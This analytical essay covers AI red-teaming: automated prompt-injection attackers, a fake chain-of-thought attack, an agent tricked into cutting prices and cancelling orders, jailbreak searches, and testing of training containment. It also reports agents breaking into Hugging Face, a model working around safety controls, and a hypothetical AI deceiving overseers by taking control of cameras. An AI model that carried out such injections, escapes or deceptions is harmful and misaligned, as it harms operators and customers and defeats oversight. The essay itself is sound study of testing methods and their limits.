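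### GPT-Red

Human hours also matter less than they did, because labs increasingly use models as attackers. DeepMind's 2022 experiment had shown the appeal of this approach and its main weakness, a lack of variety. The attacker learned to ask about being invisible and little else. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes an attempt to fix this problem. One model thought up goals, such as getting advice on stealing a car, and a second learned to achieve them. The second model earned one reward for achieving the given goal and another for attacks that differed from its earlier ones.

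GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, has opponents that learn to resist it. OpenAI concentrated on prompt injection. According to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, the researchers began with a language model that had not been trained to hack. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes the later steps.

GPT-Red trained in a large set of simulated workplaces, where a target model had a job to do, such as searching files, reading email or editing code. Each workplace had its own threat model, which specified what GPT-Red could alter (such as part of a file or a banner on a web page) and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red wrote an injection, observed the target's response and tried again. It earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure.

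The targets were a varied group of models that were learning alongside GPT-Red. They earned a reward for both resisting the attack and completing the original job, since a model that refused to open any email would be immune to injections but useless. As the targets improved, familiar attacks stopped earning rewards, so GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied ones. Improving models by having them compete with one another is called self-play.

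After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6. The company keeps GPT-Red private because a model trained to break other models would be useful to criminals. OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on some of its largest post-training runs, which follow a model's initial training on text.

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt a 2025 prompt-injection contest and ran it against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of the scenarios, while human red-teamers did in 13 per cent. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios, so the result suggests a general skill. But MIT Technology Review reports that it is poor at attacks that need a conversation with the target, which people would find fairly easy, and not yet good at using images.

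OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the live system. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it, also for 50 cents. It also got the agent to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the agent's makers, Andon Labs.

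GPT-Red's most interesting discovery was an attack that OpenAI calls a fake chain of thought. Many models write out their reasoning while working through a problem, and GPT-Red wrote text that looked like this reasoning, so the target treated a false statement as something it had already checked. This worked more than 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. Independent researchers without a model like GPT-Red found a very similar attack at around the same time, in a contest that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack first.

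In the tests that OpenAI reports, only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections, meaning attempts by a user to override the developer's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. When the company tried some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, "fewer than 23%" worked, according to MIT Technology Review, down from more than 90 per cent against GPT-5. The 0.05 per cent figure is an average over all of GPT-Red's attempts in those tests, but an attacker who knew the strongest attacks would use those. Both GPT-5.6 figures also measure resistance to the model that helped to train it, so they may overstate its resistance to attackers who use different methods.

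OpenAI still uses human red-teamers. One method is to have GPT-Red search for variations on an attack that a person has invented. Anthropic is moving automated testing towards longer exchanges, where GPT-Red is weak. In a November 2026 paper described by Business Standard, the company criticises single-prompt tests and recommends having one model play a user who reacts to each answer. The model under test fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

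### 700,000 GPU hours

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 with other automated methods, including reinforcement learning and programs that repeatedly adjusted a prompt to make it more effective. It says that it spent more than 700,000 "A100e GPU hours" on the search, which is equivalent to running a thousand Nvidia A100 chips for about 29 days.

The testers then checked whether a jailbreak would be useful to a criminal by trying each one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and counting how many the model completed. A task could take hundreds of steps, and the attacker had to get past every safeguard along the way. With blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0 per cent of the tasks under the best jailbreak, almost as many as the 83.6 per cent it completed without one. With the safeguards on, the success rate was 10.0 per cent in the first internal campaign. OpenAI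 then strengthened the safeguards, and the rate fell to zero.

The zero applies only to that one attack. The company thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. The 700,000 hours are therefore evidence of how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak by OpenAI's methods. UK AISI's testers, using their own methods, often needed only hours. A search can use a lot of computing power and still be narrow, just as GPT-Red could succeed at injections without being good at conversation.

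OpenAI also said it would keep running automated red-teaming during deployment. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff reproduce it, change the safeguards and retry the jailbreak. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says the company checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

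Red-teaming that continues after release can catch an attack that nobody had thought of beforehand, or a fault in a safeguard that the company changed later. But customers, including hostile ones, are using the model in the meantime, so the company has to find and fix a weakness before someone exploits it. That is a less demanding aim than releasing a model without the weakness, and probably a more realistic one.

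### From chat answers to the lab's own walls

Early red-teamers mostly looked for harmful text. As models began to use computers, red-teamers also had to examine the models' actions. GPT-Red's vending machine is a small example. OpenAI also set GPT-Red against Codex, its programming agent, in ten scenarios where the goal was to make Codex send out private data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that was instructed to attack but not specially trained to do so.

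The company later used its automated attackers to try to extract another secret, the private reasoning that its models produce before answering. Competitors could use this reasoning to train their own models without the original's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that the average success rate of extraction attempts fell from 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra, with its original safeguards, to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra, with stronger ones.

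A larger change came after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Most red-teaming had tested what outsiders might do to a model or with it, but OpenAI now had to worry about what an unreleased model might do to others. It paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code, and began strengthening the systems in which it trains and tests them.

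OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's new arrangement for containing models in training. The models have no live internet access and run inside sandboxes, which limit what a program may do, and virtual machines, which separate it from the underlying computer. A further barrier cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI continuously red-teams this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, get past the security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

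Strong models are sensible testers here because the containment has to hold against models of about that strength. But the next model may be better at escaping than any that took part in the test. Besides containment, OpenAI monitors what the models do and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it goes to customers.

On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work with its staff and use its models to look for weaknesses in the company's own systems. This is close to traditional red-teaming in computer security, except that AI models do part of the attacking.

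OpenAI has also begun using models to test whether other models misbehave without encouragement from a malicious user. Its *How we measure alignment* lists this as one of three approaches, alongside fixed tests and observation of models in use. The company treats all three as imperfect substitutes for putting a model in every possible situation, which it acknowledges it cannot do.

Later in November, OpenAI gave four outside organisations longer internal access. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can get access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the engineers responsible, depending on what they need. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.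 Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests. OpenAI linked the scheme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

Much of this work is evaluation or auditing rather than red-teaming in the narrow sense. It could still correct one of red-teaming's oldest problems: the company decides what the testers examine. How far it does so will depend on whether assessors can choose their own questions and publish unfavorable findings. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but the assessments have only just begun.

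### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, down from months. Some testers of OpenAI's forthcoming o3 model expected to get less than a week. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the work. One of them, who had tested GPT-4, said that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

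OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It did not deny that testing time had fallen. When OpenAI released o3 later that month, METR wrote that it had evaluated the model "in a relatively short time".

Google faced a related complaint after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without the usual safety document. A manager told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the company had already done safety testing and adversarial red-teaming, but without the document, outsiders could not tell how much of either it had done.

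The known testing periods from 2026 are longer than a few days, but much shorter than the roughly six months between the start of GPT-4's expert testing and its release. The private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 had more than a month. SecureBio first got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release on 17 November. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report seven days later, which left OpenAI four days to act on the report before release.

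OpenAI says in its November account that it has also paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and that its new requirements slow down releases. In a lawsuit filed that month, reported by ITPro, the state of California accuses OpenAI of having a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation concerns the company's general conduct rather than the length of any test. The delays came after the Hugging Face break-in, so they don't show how long testers will get when there has been no recent incident.

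Red-teamers can find a serious fault quickly. SecureBio delivered its first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra within four days. After switching to a version without the outer classifiers, it had found that the model itself rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every such request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would have had some protection anyway. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusals after seeing their resistance to jailbreaks get worse.

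SecureBio could work so quickly because it already had a benchmark for this behaviour and results from earlier models for comparison. Automation makes such checks even faster. It is less clear whether automation can replace the months a GPT-4 tester spent getting to know an unfamiliar model, because no one can prepare a benchmark for a danger they have not thought of.

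## Four kinds of safety claim and what worst-case reasoning requires

After a red-teaming campaign, a company might say that its model rarely gives harmful answers, that a disaster is unlikely, that no user could cause one, or that no user could cause one without months of work. These claims need different evidence, and some notation helps distinguish them.

Let x be an input to the system and h(x) the harm that follows, on a scale where 0 means none. An input can be one message, but for serious misuse it makes more sense to treat everything an attacker sends over a project as one input. A model may answer the same message differently each time, so x also has to include the random numbers the model uses to choose its words.

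### Average, tail, worst case and bounded worst case

An average-case claim is about the mean of h over a distribution D, where D(x) is the share of all inputs that x makes up:

E[h(x)] = Σ D(x) · h(x)

In its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol would break its rule against harassment. h is 1 if a reply breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the mean is the rate of violations. OpenAI took past conversations with the older GPT-5.5, from users who allow such use of their data, and had the new model write a replacement for the last reply. An automatic grader then labelled the new replies. D is therefore whatever those users asked GPT-5.5.

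Another choice of D can give a very different figure. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on harmful requests in seven languages, 96.34 per cent of the replies were harmless and 3.66 per cent were not. Every request in Anthropic's set was harmful, while few in ordinary traffic are, so this rate doesn't show that Claude is the more dangerous model, even though it is hundreds of times higher than OpenAI's. An average-case guarantee also lapses when the inputs change, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out. If someone posts a working jailbreak and thousands of people copy it, the inputs no longer follow the D that the company measured.

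A tail claim is about the probability that the harm exceeds some limit L:

P(h(x) > L)

When h takes only the values 0 and 1, this is the same as the average. The two differ when some failures are much worse than others. For example, one system might do 1 unit of harm in each of a million conversations, while another does none in 999,999 of them and a million units in the last. Both average 1 unit per conversation, but only the second ever exceeds a limit of 1,000.

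Anthropic makes a tail claim when it writes that its protections make catastrophic risk from chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible" for Opus 5. In the September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. These findings are consistent because small failures can be rare while the chance of a very large one rises.

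Neither of Anthropic's risk estimates includes a number or a period of time. The period matters because small risks add up over many conversations. Suppose each conversation independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending in catastrophe. A test of a million conversations would have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding no catastrophe, but a company that hosted a billion would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one.

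In a worst-case claim, D disappears:

max h(x) over all x in S ≤ L

S is a stated set of inputs, such as every message of up to 10,000 characters. A single bad input makes the claim false, however rare it is. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims this for its whole system. Anthropic says it does not expect its classifiers to be "perfectly robust", and OpenAI expects some jailbreaks to remain. OpenAI does report a "worst-case defender success rate" for GPT-5.6, but S there includes only attack strategies it already knew from its own earlier red-teaming. OpenAI ran these attacks against the model without the full production safeguards.

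A bounded worst-case claim limits the attacker instead. Let A(b, k) be all attackers with budget b, which covers time, money and skill, and access k. If x_a is the most harmful input that attacker a manages to find, the claim is:

max h(x_a) over all a in A(b, k) ≤ L

OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow to find comes close to this, though the company doesn't say how slow. Anthropic reports how much testing Opus 5 received but doesn't make the claim. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent roughly 100 hours on the safeguards and completed one of its harmful cyber tasks using prompts written for that task, but found no new universal strategy. Another company, 10a Labs, spent around 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also completed none in 150 attempts per task. These results don't establish that nobody with similar skill and access could find a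 new universal jailbreak in 100 hours, because that claim covers every such attacker, and one who wasn't tested might succeed.

Which claim matters depends on how bad a single failure can be. DeepMind (2019) explained that the usual practice of testing a model on data held back from its training reveals its average performance, and that developers must also ensure acceptable performance in the worst case. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) distinguish settings where no single action can be catastrophic, in which developers aim for good average performance, from settings where one can, in which they have to avoid the worst failures. An average is therefore a reasonable measure of how often a chatbot is rude, but a poor measure of its help with biological weapons.

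### Reasoning from the worst case

People who reason from the worst case assume that a possibility they cannot rule out is true, then ask whether the system is still safe. If it is, they don't need to know how likely the possibility was. If it isn't, they have to change the system or find a good reason to rule the possibility out.

The habit is old in computer security. Schneier, in *The Security Mindset* (2008), recalls opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send off for the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post, but Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. He also describes SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He suggested painting it on someone else's valuables and calling the police. The liquid proves ownership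 only if the owner applied it, and nothing about the liquid ensures that. Schneier found this flaw by thinking about how the product could be misused, without needing to test it on a large number of households.

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), has made this kind of reasoning into a research method. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes proposing a way to train an AI and then looking for any plausible story in which the AI deceives its makers and resists correction. One proposal is to show people predicted videos of what the AI's plans would lead to, and to train it to choose plans they like. In Christiano's story, the AI understands the world better than the people do and finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and shows them a pleasant fiction. He doesn't know whether this would ever happen, but he rejects the proposal because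 he can't find anything in the story that contradicts what he knows. ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows, uses the same loop, which *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* sums up as "propose solutions" and "generate counterexamples".

The method limits pessimism by requiring a story to be consistent with the facts. Christiano once imagined an AI that simulated the world atom by atom, including the computer it was running on, but dropped that version when he realised that no computer could do this. A more realistic version raised the same difficulty. He doesn't expect the method to prove safety. At best, he thinks, researchers will have convincing arguments and some years of failing to think of a plausible failure, so their case, like one based on red-teaming, would rest partly on a search that found nothing. But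 one of his stories can rule out a whole family of training methods before anyone has built them, whereas a model's refusal of a red-teamer's prompt is evidence mainly about that prompt and others like it.

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, argues that the right reply to someone who calls such stories far-fetched depends on why one is assuming the worst, and that people often confuse the reasons. If a hostile AI proposes plans and ten clever people check them, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if harmful plans are a tiny share of all plans, because it is looking for one. By contrast, the process that trains a model is not trying to produce a dangerous one, so the share of possible models that are safe matters. If half the models it might produce were safe, there would be a 50 per cent chance of getting a safe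 one.

Cryptographers have another reason to reason from the worst case. They assume an eavesdropper reads every message, though they know this is usually false, because a method that protects messages even then will also work in easier conditions. A comment on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than a realistic one.

The distinction between an adversary and bad luck applies to red-teaming. An average or tail claim describes fairly well the risk to someone who asks an ordinary medical question and happens to get a dangerous answer. But someone who wants ransomware will keep trying inputs until one works. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) similarly argues that it is much harder to keep a computer system out of strange states when an attacker is selecting for them than when they come up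 only by accident. Shlegeris allows two ways to reassure people who face an adversary, which are to argue that the harmful options don't exist (a worst-case claim) or that they are too hard for the adversary to find (a bounded claim).

### The argument for red-teaming

Could a campaign ever justify a claim of either sort? The best argument that it could has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Testers look for the worst outcome.
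2. They can reach the failures that an attacker could reach.
3. They search at least as hard as attackers will.
4. The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
5. So a campaign that finds nothing bounds the worst case.

Each premise rules out an advantage an attacker might have over the testers. If attackers have no better aim, no wider reach and no more persistence, and the model doesn't change its behaviour after the test, then the testers should already have found whatever an attacker could find, even without trying every input. This supports a worst-case claim limited to attackers no better than the testers, which is probably the most a company could hope for.

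Every premise is open to doubt. Anthropic's crowdworkers never tried role-play, UK AISI found jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours, even after OpenAI's huge automated search, and models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. Even testers who match the attackers in every respect can miss something by chance. But the premise about what testers look for comes first, because the others matter much less if the testers are looking for something else.

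### Do testers look for the worst outcome?

Campaigns often start from a threat model, and writing one involves worst-case thinking. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI started with three cyber disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banking systems. It then asked what currently stops criminal groups and mid-tier states from causing them, and designed its safeguards to keep those obstacles in place. In biology, it wrote four scenarios about novel threats, shared them with trusted outsiders and developed six tasks to test its defences.

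When red-teamers attempted the six tasks, the safeguards caught 93.5 per cent of their key prompts. OpenAI calls this an early result. The figure is an average over prompts, although the scenarios behind it are about worst cases, so readers can't tell whether the missed 6.5 per cent were minor or involved the steps a weapon-maker would need most.

Testers also respond to what they are paid for. Suppose a tester can spend an eight-hour day finding one minor jailbreak an hour, worth $50 each, or looking for a severe one worth $5,000, with a 5 per cent chance of success. She would earn $400 from the minor jailbreaks, but only $250 on average from looking for the severe one. The DEF CON contestants who collected $50 prizes in 2024 made a similar choice. Salaried employees may also favour minor jailbreaks if their manager counts findings.

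One reply is that a lab can change what it rewards. OpenAI had the private organisations that tested GPT-5.6 concentrate on universal jailbreaks. An attack had to produce prohibited output on several examples before OpenAI tried it on longer tasks, so a collection of attacks that each worked on only one example would not have met the standard. Anthropic's biology bug bounty works on the same principle.

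Another reply is that findings that take little effort can still be useful. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* discusses whether Schneier's ants could do any harm. Perhaps they couldn't, but the trick shows that the company doesn't check who is asking, which could matter if it ever mailed something more dangerous. Similarly, a tester who gets a rude poem by writing her request in code may have found a method that also works for ransomware. Unskilled attackers will probably try the easy methods first, too. A campaign that finds and blocks these methods may support a bounded claim about people with little time, even if it provides little evidence about experts.

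These replies show that testers can aim at serious failures, but someone still has to decide which failures are serious. Anthropic ranks jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks they work on, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain them. Its example of a "critical severity" jailbreak scores high on all four. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first. But a jailbreak that gave enormous help with a single weapon would not match the example, nor would one that worked for everything but was very hard to discover. Either could produce the largest value of h. Anthropic's statement that it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak therefore does not rule out either kind.

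The one task that Trajectory Labs completed raises the same problem. The prompts may not work on other tasks, but some attackers need only one success.

The premise is true of only some campaigns, depending largely on what the organisers ask for and pay for. Companies could help outsiders judge whether it is true of a particular campaign by publishing the testers' instructions and pay terms.

### A filter with one secret

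Now suppose the testers care only about the worst outcome. A company's model has a filter that blocks every harmful request unless it contains a secret 12-character string, which a programmer added while fixing a bug and then forgot. Each character is a lower-case letter or a digit, so there are 36^12, or about 4.7 billion billion, possible strings. The testers try a million random strings in harmful requests, and the filter blocks every request.

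The testers had about a one in 4.7 trillion chance of hitting the right string. They would almost certainly have got the same result whether or not the filter had a bypass, so anyone who gave a bypass a 50 per cent chance beforehand should still do so. A colleague who read the filter's code found the bypass in a few minutes.

While the string stays secret, the average harm and the probability of a catastrophe are both close to zero. The worst case is as bad as if there were no filter. The bounded worst case depends on the attacker's access, because someone at the chat window with a million guesses will almost certainly fail, while a former employee who has seen the code can succeed on the first try. *AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access by how much an attacker can see, and warns against relying on secrecy. If the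 former employee posts the string online, the probability of a catastrophe could rise sharply overnight, even with the filter unchanged.

The search in this example would be easy if the filter took slightly longer to reply for each correct character at the start of the string. The testers could then work out one character at a time, with at most 36 tries for each, and find the whole string within 432 attempts. If they searched this way and found nothing, they would have good evidence that there is no such bypass. Because a near miss would give them a hint, 432 failed attempts of this kind are stronger evidence than a million without hints.

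Language models probably fall somewhere in between. Red-teamers learn from refusals, especially if they can see the classifiers' verdicts, as the GPT-5.6 testers could. But nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way a programmer reads a filter's code.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, make a more general version of this argument by comparing red-teaming with software testing. The number of routes through a program grows exponentially with the number of choices in it. A program with 60 yes-or-no choices in a row has more than a billion billion routes, so testers can only try a sample. To infer the program's overall reliability from that sample, they have to assume something about how its errors are distributed. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the same is true of language models. The filter's testers face a smaller version of this problem,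 since they can't tell from a million identical refusals alone whether the filter has no bypass or has one that gives no hints.

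## Which failures a campaign reaches and which it misses

The second premise in the argument for red-teaming is that testers can find the failures an attacker could find. An attacker can write in any language, upload any kind of file and continue a conversation for days, whereas a campaign has a fixed scope and a team with particular skills. Researchers sometimes reduce coverage to one number, which can hide most of these differences. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories an automated attacker triggered. One successful prompt per category would give a perfect score, even if all six were short messages in English.

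### The dimensions of coverage

Coverage varies most obviously by type of harm. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks by the harms they studied. Of these, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that are unacceptable in any context, such as leaking private data. Another 14 covered both and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues think researchers have put too much effort into the disputed harms, but that group includes serious ones, such as requests for bomb-making instructions.

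Most testing is in English, as Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). They cite JailBench, a Chinese set of test prompts that exposed serious weaknesses which English-centred sets had missed. Microsoft's red team tested the company's Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, as Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues describe in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Microsoft had done the models' safety training only in English, but their refusals carried over well to the other three languages. All four languages have plenty of text to train on, so the result may not hold for languages with less, such as Welsh or Hausa.

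The same team found that a model able to read images refused harmful requests typed into the chat but was much easier to jailbreak when the team put the instructions in an image.

Red-teaming can also miss weaknesses that come with new tools. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that newly developed tests showed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were easier to misuse when they operated a computer through its screen. The models sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Customers were already using Opus 4.5 by then, so its pre-release tests had either missed this weakness or not shown its extent.

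Testers without the right expertise may trigger a fault and fail to recognise it, a risk Anthropic's researchers saw with their crowdworkers in 2022. Automatic grading has the same problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues think language models can judge whether a reply is hateful, but they want specialists to judge replies on subjects like medicine and chemical weapons.

Access to the model's internals determines which attacks a tester can try. Google's outside testers could not see the internals of Gemini 2.5 Pro. One paper in Feffer and colleagues' survey compared the internal activity of a safety-trained model with that of a version without the training, then used the difference to steer the safety-trained model into writing toxic text. Nobody can do this through a chat window. Most attackers can't do it to a closed model either, so this gap in testing matters most when a company publishes the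 weights or someone steals them.

Testers may also examine a different system from the one customers get. Google's outside testers did not test the final version of Gemini 2.5, and UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, found that settings could change attack success rates by tens of percentage points. Its clearest contrast within one model family was between Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning.

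With conversation length included, there are eight dimensions. If each had only five settings, there would be 390,625 combinations, and the 9,000 hours that outsiders spent on GPT-5 would allow about 83 seconds for each. Safety training often carries over from one setting to another, as it did across Microsoft's four languages, so testers don't need to try every combination, but they can't assume that it will carry over. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make sure that results are informative outside the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, adds that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a system, and from there to several AI systems working together.

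### Single prompts and long conversations

A test made up of single prompts will miss attackers who work towards a harmful request gradually. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives advice on designing, running and reporting safety tests. Anthropic observes there that when it calls a model safer than its predecessor, the company means that the model scored better on tests somebody built.

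Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may seem harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intent to target vulnerable people. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's warning that a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth.

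A longer script would not fully solve the problem, because a script can't react to what the model writes. This is why Anthropic has a second model play the user. One inappropriate reply fails the whole conversation, so the failure rate depends heavily on how long the conversation is. If each reply independently had a 1 per cent chance of being inappropriate, the model would fail about 5 per cent of five-reply conversations and 18 per cent of twenty-reply ones. Two companies that both report failures per conversation may therefore have measured different things.

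Cisco tested 15 models with both single prompts and longer conversations, and for eight of them the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by more than 15 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning Grok 4.1 Fast did well against single prompts but much worse in conversation. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, 34.05 per cent of single prompts succeeded but only 7.89 per cent of the longer attacks, the lowest rate in the group. The conversations must have opened differently from the single prompts, or they would have succeeded at least as often, so the gaps reflect the choice of attack as well as its length. Cisco has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but Nova's result suggests that it didn't simply design the longer test to make every model look bad.

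*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024) reports that human red-teamers got past defences on more than 70 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, while automated single-prompt attacks had succeeded against the same defences less than 10 per cent of the time. The paper presents 537 successful human conversations, which averaged between five and six prompts each, so these figures don't separate the effect of using people from the effect of using more prompts.

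Anthropic also criticises tests that only count refusals. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well, yet it would fail someone in crisis who needed support and directions to human help. A red-teamer who looks only for forbidden answers would miss this failure too. Automated graders can miss even a forbidden answer, because they may rate a reply as safe if it includes a warning and overlook the harmful information beside it. Anthropic advises developers to check these graders against human experts and to report how uncertain the results are.

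### The charge of "security theater"

In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises to find out what companies meant by the term. The six were the tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Claude, and the 2023 DEF CON contest. The organisers differed over what red-teaming was for, which version of a model to test, who should test it and what should happen afterwards. Some ran a single round, while others used early results to plan later ones. Two of the exercises lasted six or seven months, but members of the public who took part in such work typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task.

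All six exercises uncovered problems, and none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half resulted in published examples of the harmful behaviour. Companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked. In 20 of the 104 papers, people wrote the attacks by hand, and in 42 they had help from AI. Another 14 used programs that kept altering a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 targeted a particular part of the system, such as its training data.

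Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without doing much to protect them. They worry that a company could use having red-teamed a model as a stamp of approval, without explaining what it found or fixed. They still see some value in the work, since in every case red-teamers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They acknowledge that they could see only what companies had published.

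The best reply from practitioners comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose team had tested more than 100 Microsoft products by October 2024. They don't claim that red-teaming can guarantee safety. Their first lesson is to understand what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model might help one customer write stories and another summarise patients' records. Benchmarks measure harms already defined, whereas red-teamers can look for new ones in each setting. Automation helps them test more widely, but people still have to decide what to look for and whether a model's response is harmful.

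Another of Microsoft's lessons is that "you don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". Gradients measure how small changes to an input would alter a model's output, and attackers who can see inside a model can use them to design very effective prompts. In Microsoft's experience, simpler methods often work just as well, including handwritten jailbreaks and attacks on the ordinary software around the model. A team that concentrated on the model would have missed an outdated component in one AI video-processing product, which allowed a specially made file to reach the company's internal network.

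*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* ends with the lesson that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. It recommends repeated rounds of breaking and fixing to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. This resembles a bounded worst-case claim, though the paper gives no figure for the cost.

Bullwinkel and colleagues make a good case that red-teaming helps the people building a product. The charge that it is security theater is mostly about what everyone else learns from it. Microsoft's product teams can see what the testers found and check that the problem is fixed, but a customer who knows only that a test took place can do neither. Labs have since published more. OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, for instance, covers the testers' access and what counted as a successful jailbreak, two of the details Feffer and colleagues wanted companies to report.

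### Do campaigns mainly find typical failures?

There is good evidence that short campaigns mostly find the failures that are easiest to produce. Feffer and colleagues report that crowds with little time kept returning to subjects where attacks succeeded easily, and may have left harder ones untested. Contestants at DEF CON in 2023 mostly got models to make factual errors. Cisco (2026) found that failures on single prompts clustered in a few kinds of content, mainly hate speech, profanity and specialised advice.

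The published record probably exaggerates the pattern, because testers working on national security kept the details of their findings private, while companies can publish mild failures, such as a rude poem, with little risk. Even so, a team that can break a model with a simple attack has little reason to spend a week on a difficult one, and its report will not show whether the difficult one would have worked.

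Experts change what a campaign finds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, experts chose different risks to test than crowdsourced testers did, and explored them in more detail. Feffer and colleagues didn't count how many faults both groups found, and no frontier lab is known to have published such a count for its own testers.

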